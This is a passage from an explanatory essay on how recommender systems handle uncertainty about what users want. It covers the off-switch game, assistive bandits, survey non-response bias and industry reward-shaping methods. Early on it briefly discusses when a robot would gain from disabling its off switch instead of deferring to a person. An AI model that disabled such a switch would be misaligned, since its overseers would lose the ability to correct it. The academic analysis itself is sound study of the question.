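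where $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and when the person's decision depends more strongly on $U$. With $\mu = 1$ and a person who never errs, waiting is worth 0.40 if $\sigma$ is 2 but only 0.004 if $\sigma$ is 0.5. An overconfident recommender would therefore see almost no reason to ask, even if it was badly wrong about what users want.

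The argument also fails when people choose badly. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. In the autoplay example, if the viewer taps "continue" 90% of the time regardless of whether she will regret it, asking is worth only 0.45, less than playing the episode without asking. A prompt at midnight may just trigger the impulse that autoplay relies on. A limit she sets the next morning might be better evidence of what she wants.

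In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the game's value was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior, so designers can't solve the problem by making the system as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from, and a recommender has millions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any belief and any pattern of human error, on the grounds that the original assumptions are typically unrealistic.

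The model also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only evidence about $U$, which limits how well it applies to recommenders. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources of evidence, the robot might have a reason to disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. A recommender has such a source in its logs. If its designers assume that clicks reveal what people want, it will calculate that it has little to gain from asking.

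### A trial or a question

Exploration and deference are different responses to uncertainty. A bandit algorithm is more likely to show a new video whose click rate is unknown, because showing it helps estimate that rate. But if the click rate is well known and the video may leave people worse off, recording more clicks won't reveal whether it does. A system that defers would ask users, or, if it couldn't ask, hold the video back when its expected value was negative.

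The two also depend on each other. A site can ask people about a video only if they have seen it, so exploration that keeps showing B to a small share of users is useful even though B's click rate is no longer in doubt.

### When users are still finding out what they like

An assistance game assumes that the person knows $\theta$, but someone who has just started listening to jazz may not know which styles they like. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, model a user who is learning too. Each round has three steps:

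1. The user suggests an arm, based on the rewards so far.
2. The helper sees the suggestion but no rewards, and picks that arm or a different one.
3. The user sees the reward of the arm the helper picked.

A simple helper picks whichever arm the user has suggested most often. This works well for a user who knows their favourites and occasionally makes a mistake. It can fail for a user who is still learning and always suggests the arm that has done best so far, because after some early bad luck the two can settle on a mediocre arm and never leave it. Chan and colleagues prove that average regret goes to zero if the helper also tries every arm on a fixed schedule, less and less often over time, and the user suggests the arm with the best average more often than any other.

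In the experiments, a neural network helped simulated users choose among four arms for 50 rounds. The table shows the change in total reward compared with no help.

| How the simulated user learns | Helper with the right model of the user | Helper that assumes the user already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
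| A noisy rule similar to UCB | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index, a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the helper assumed that users already know what they like, four of the five learners did worse than with no helper. After five choices by an epsilon-greedy learner, a posterior based on this assumption was also less accurate about the true rewards than the uniform prior.

A user who switches arms after every failure does poorly alone, but with help this user's regret fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided strategy. Help works well here because each of the user's suggestions reveals whether the last arm produced a reward. By the same logic, a listener who skips every disappointing song is easier to help than one who lets everything play.

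In another version, the helper either picks an arm or lets the user pick. The helper learned to try all the arms first so that the user could compare them, then watch what the user picked and stick with its best guess. For the jazz beginner, this would mean playing a range of styles, watching what they search for afterwards, and recommending more of that. Exploration here helps the user learn as well as the system, a benefit that ordinary bandit theory doesn't include.

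No real people took part, and the arms' rewards never changed. The table also shows that the results depend heavily on knowing how people learn, since the helper trained for the Gittins user made four of the other five kinds of user worse off, counting one who already knew the best arm. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extends the model to people who avoid risk, but its robot can observe the rewards, which removes the main difficulty.

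### What 800 answers are worth

Suppose the site with items A and B asks people who clicked whether they were glad, and gets 400 answers about each item.

| | Click rate | Glad, among those who answered | Glad users per 100 views | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 10% | 160 of 400 | 4.0 | 0.24 |
| Item B | 6% | 320 of 400 | 4.8 | 0.12 |

The difference is 0.8, and its standard error is $\sqrt{0.24^2+0.12^2} \approx 0.27$, so B leads by about 2.9 standard errors. If the people who answered are typical, the chance that B is worth more rises from 30% to over 99%.

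Switching from A to B would then please 8,000 more people per million views. To get 800 answers at a 2% response rate, the site has to interrupt 40,000 people with the survey. If that spoils the visit for one in ten of them, the 4,000 spoiled visits offset the gain from the first 500,000 views after the switch.

Acting on the answer could cost the company much more than asking. Clicks fall from 10 to 6 per 100 views, so a site that is paid per click would lose 40% of its income from that place on the page. Over time, it might recover some of this if happier users came back more often.

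The site can also work out which questions to skip. If only 3% of viewers click on a third item, it can please at most 3 people per 100 views, so no survey result could put it ahead of B. A system that kept a posterior over each item's value could use its few surveys on items where an answer might change the ranking.

### When satisfied people answer more often

The calculation assumed that people who answered were as likely to be glad as those who didn't. Suppose instead that the site sent the survey to 20,000 clickers of each item, and that glad and disappointed clickers of A were equally likely to answer, but glad clickers of B answered 2.8% of the time and disappointed ones only 0.93%. The site would then receive exactly the answers in the table. For B, the 320 glad answers would represent about 11,430 glad clickers, and the 80 disappointed answers about 8,570 disappointed ones. Only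 57% of B's clickers would be glad, so B would please 3.4 people per 100 views and A would be the better item.

The standard error doesn't reveal this problem, because it measures only random variation among those who answer. If the site collected ten times as many answers at the same response rates, it would become more certain of the wrong result. The ranking is wrong because the bias differs between the items, not simply because glad people answer more. If they were three times as likely to answer about both items, A's estimate would fall to 1.8 and B would still rank higher.

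*Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) defines non-response bias as the difference between the average answer everyone would give and the average from those who did answer. If $r$ is the response rate, and $\mu_r$ and $\mu_n$ are the averages for people who answer and people who don't, the bias is

$$(1-r)(\mu_n-\mu_r).$$

When only 2% of users respond, the survey estimate is off by 98% of the difference between respondents and nonrespondents. Without assumptions about the nonrespondents, the survey shows only that between 1.6% and 99.6% of the users who clicked on B were glad.

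Real surveys can overrepresent satisfied users. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) studied a large Google recommender where users answered about 2% of surveys, and found that response rates rose with satisfaction. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) used a model to infer missing ratings for a customer chat service, and concluded that most customers who gave no rating had probably been dissatisfied.

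The Google team's remedy is inverse propensity weighting, which weights each survey answer by the inverse of that person's chance of answering. One part of the model predicts this chance. In a live test, the method reduced unsatisfying experiences overall, and reduced them more among people who rarely answer surveys.

The method corrects only for differences that the recorded features can predict. If glad and disappointed clickers of B have the same recorded features, the model predicts the same chance of answering for all of them, so every answer gets the same weight and the estimate stays at 80%. A site could check for this problem by paying a small random sample of clickers enough that nearly all of them answer, then comparing the result with its usual survey.

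### Survey answers as part of the reward

Companies have built predicted survey answers into their rewards in several ways. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a large Google platform, probably YouTube. A later version, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), explains the design in detail. The researchers had more than two million survey ratings, from one to five stars, and found that people who had finished the same share of an item often rated it very differently.

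Their system multiplies the engagement reward by the predicted chance that the user would give four or five stars, and sets the reward to zero if that chance is below 75%. If engagement is measured in minutes, ten minutes of watching counts as eight when the predicted chance of satisfaction is 80%, and as zero when it is 70%. Multiplying without the cut-off reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement.

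The team tested this for over a month in one of the systems that choose items for ranking. Engagement that a separate model classified as satisfying rose by 0.23%, and engagement it classified as unsatisfying fell by 0.93%. Survey responses also improved, with 0.48% more five-star ratings and 1.89% fewer ratings of one or two stars. Users dismissed 3.03% fewer items, although dismissals were not part of the reward. Because these separate measures agree, the result is more convincing than a gain in predicted satisfaction alone.

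The system doesn't represent uncertainty about the reward. An 80% prediction based on thousands of answers has the same effect as one inferred from similar items. The platform also sends its surveys uniformly to all users, so it doesn't ask more often where it knows less.

TikTok's engineers add the predictions instead of multiplying by them. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, give the final score of a video as

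$$\sum_i w_i\, p(\text{survey}_i) + \text{other scores},$$

where each $p(\text{survey}_i)$ is the predicted chance of a particular answer, such as "I don't like it", and the weights are fixed numbers. After the launch, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. This is the same weighted sum as in the earlier sections with a few more terms, so the posterior problem is unchanged.

In the Google system's formula, a low enough prediction cancels any amount of watching, whereas in TikTok's, a video with a high predicted chance of a bad answer can still rank first if its predicted engagement is high enough.

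Sparse answers are a problem for any such system. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese platform Kuaishou shows a survey on about 0.5% of video views and that fewer than 2% of those surveys get a response. This works out to less than one answer per 10,000 views, so collecting 400 answers about one video would take at least four million views. Most videos never get that many views, so the platform has to rely on a model that generalises from other videos and people.

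Kuaishou trains a separate small set of weights on users' answers, so that the far more plentiful clicks don't outweigh them, and uses the result to adjust the main ranker. In seven-day tests on two parts of the service, watch time rose by 0.56% and 0.46%, and satisfied answers by 0.93% and 0.53%. The ranker still learned mainly from behaviour, so these tests don't show how the company's income would change if stated satisfaction took priority.

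Kuaishou's method of collecting and checking survey answers has two weaknesses. First, the survey appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or half of the video, so people who leave in disgust after three seconds usually can't answer. Second, Li, He and colleagues support the survey's validity by showing that satisfied viewers also engaged more. Some agreement is reassuring, but the survey is useful only where it disagrees with behaviour, and this check can't show which is right in those cases.

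### Working out what each person's reactions mean

Another approach tries to learn what users' reactions mean without asking them. In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) assume that each user is satisfied with an item, indifferent to it or dissatisfied with it, but that the system observes only reactions such as clicks, likes and shares. Users may differ in how they use these reactions.

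One method tries to predict which item a user saw from who the user is and how they reacted. Suppose a system picks one of ten images at random, so each has a 10% chance of being shown. One user shares only photographs of mountains. When she shares something, a model can assign a 35% probability to the image she saw. Another user shares everything, so his shares don't help predict which image he saw, and the probability stays at 10%. The method therefore counts her share as a real reaction and his as indifference.

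The cut-off is twice the original chance, here 20%. The derivation assumes that a user is indifferent to more than half of what a random policy would show. Knowing that the user was indifferent can then at most double the chance that any particular image was shown, so a higher chance must come from satisfaction or dissatisfaction. To separate those two, the system needs a definitely negative signal, such as a dislike, and the engineer's estimate of how often dissatisfied users send it.

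Maghakian and colleagues tested this on data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users. The method got 2.6% more likes and 8.2% fewer dislikes than a bandit that maximised clicks. The production system used a reward that engineers had tuned by hand. The method's differences from that system in clicks, likes and dislikes were all within the margin of error, although the researchers write in their discussion that the method outperformed it. Matching a hand-tuned reward automatically is still useful, because engineers wouldn't have to retune it whenever habits change. Later work added guarantees. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) proved the first regret bound for personal rewards, and *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extended the approach to sequences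 of decisions.

Although the reward is hidden, the method doesn't keep a distribution over it. It assumes a reaction reveals the user's state perfectly, and converts each reaction into a single value. It also assumes a person expresses satisfaction in the same way for all content. Someone who shares exactly the posts that enrage her, and never presses dislike, would look delighted, so the system would have no reason to ask her.

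### Requests in users' own words

People can express more in a sentence than in a star rating. *Bonsai* (2025), a system from Princeton, lets people describe the social media feed they want and uses a language model to help build it. Participants found relevant posts, avoided overload and felt more in control. But writing a feed took effort, which some enjoyed and others struggled with, and it raised their expectations of the result. Their feedback also suggested combining such feeds with engagement-based ones. In June 2026, Instagram introduced controls that users can write in their own words, and Facebook followed in October.

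Bonsai treats the user's description as a specification of the feed, not as uncertain evidence about what the user wants. This avoids conflicts between the description and the user's behaviour as long as the description alone determines what appears. A feed that also ranks by predicted engagement needs a rule for when the description conflicts with later clicks.

Suppose a user writes "less celebrity gossip". The app keeps showing her a little, and she clicks on 10 of the next 40 gossip posts. If the app always follows the request, she will have to notice and rewrite it when her tastes change. If it always follows recent clicks, the request will stop working within days. A system with a probability distribution over the reward could weigh the two. Say it starts 90% confident that she meant the request and still does. It also needs a click rate for each case. Suppose she would click on 30%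 of gossip posts if she really wants gossip.

If the engineers assume that people click on 20% of the gossip they would rather not see, the 10 clicks fit both explanations about equally well, and the system stays about 90% confident in her request. If they assume 5%, the same clicks reduce its confidence to about 0.1%, and it goes back to showing her a lot of gossip. The engineers can't tell from her log which assumption is right, because it doesn't mark the clicks she would rather not have made. They could estimate an average rate from a large study that asked people about such clicks, but her rate might differ, and people who don't answer would cause the same problem there.

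The app could instead ask her whether she still wants less gossip. It would probably learn more from one honest answer than from the next 40 posts. But if only 2% of users answer, the app will have to decide for the other 98% using whatever click rate its engineers assumed.
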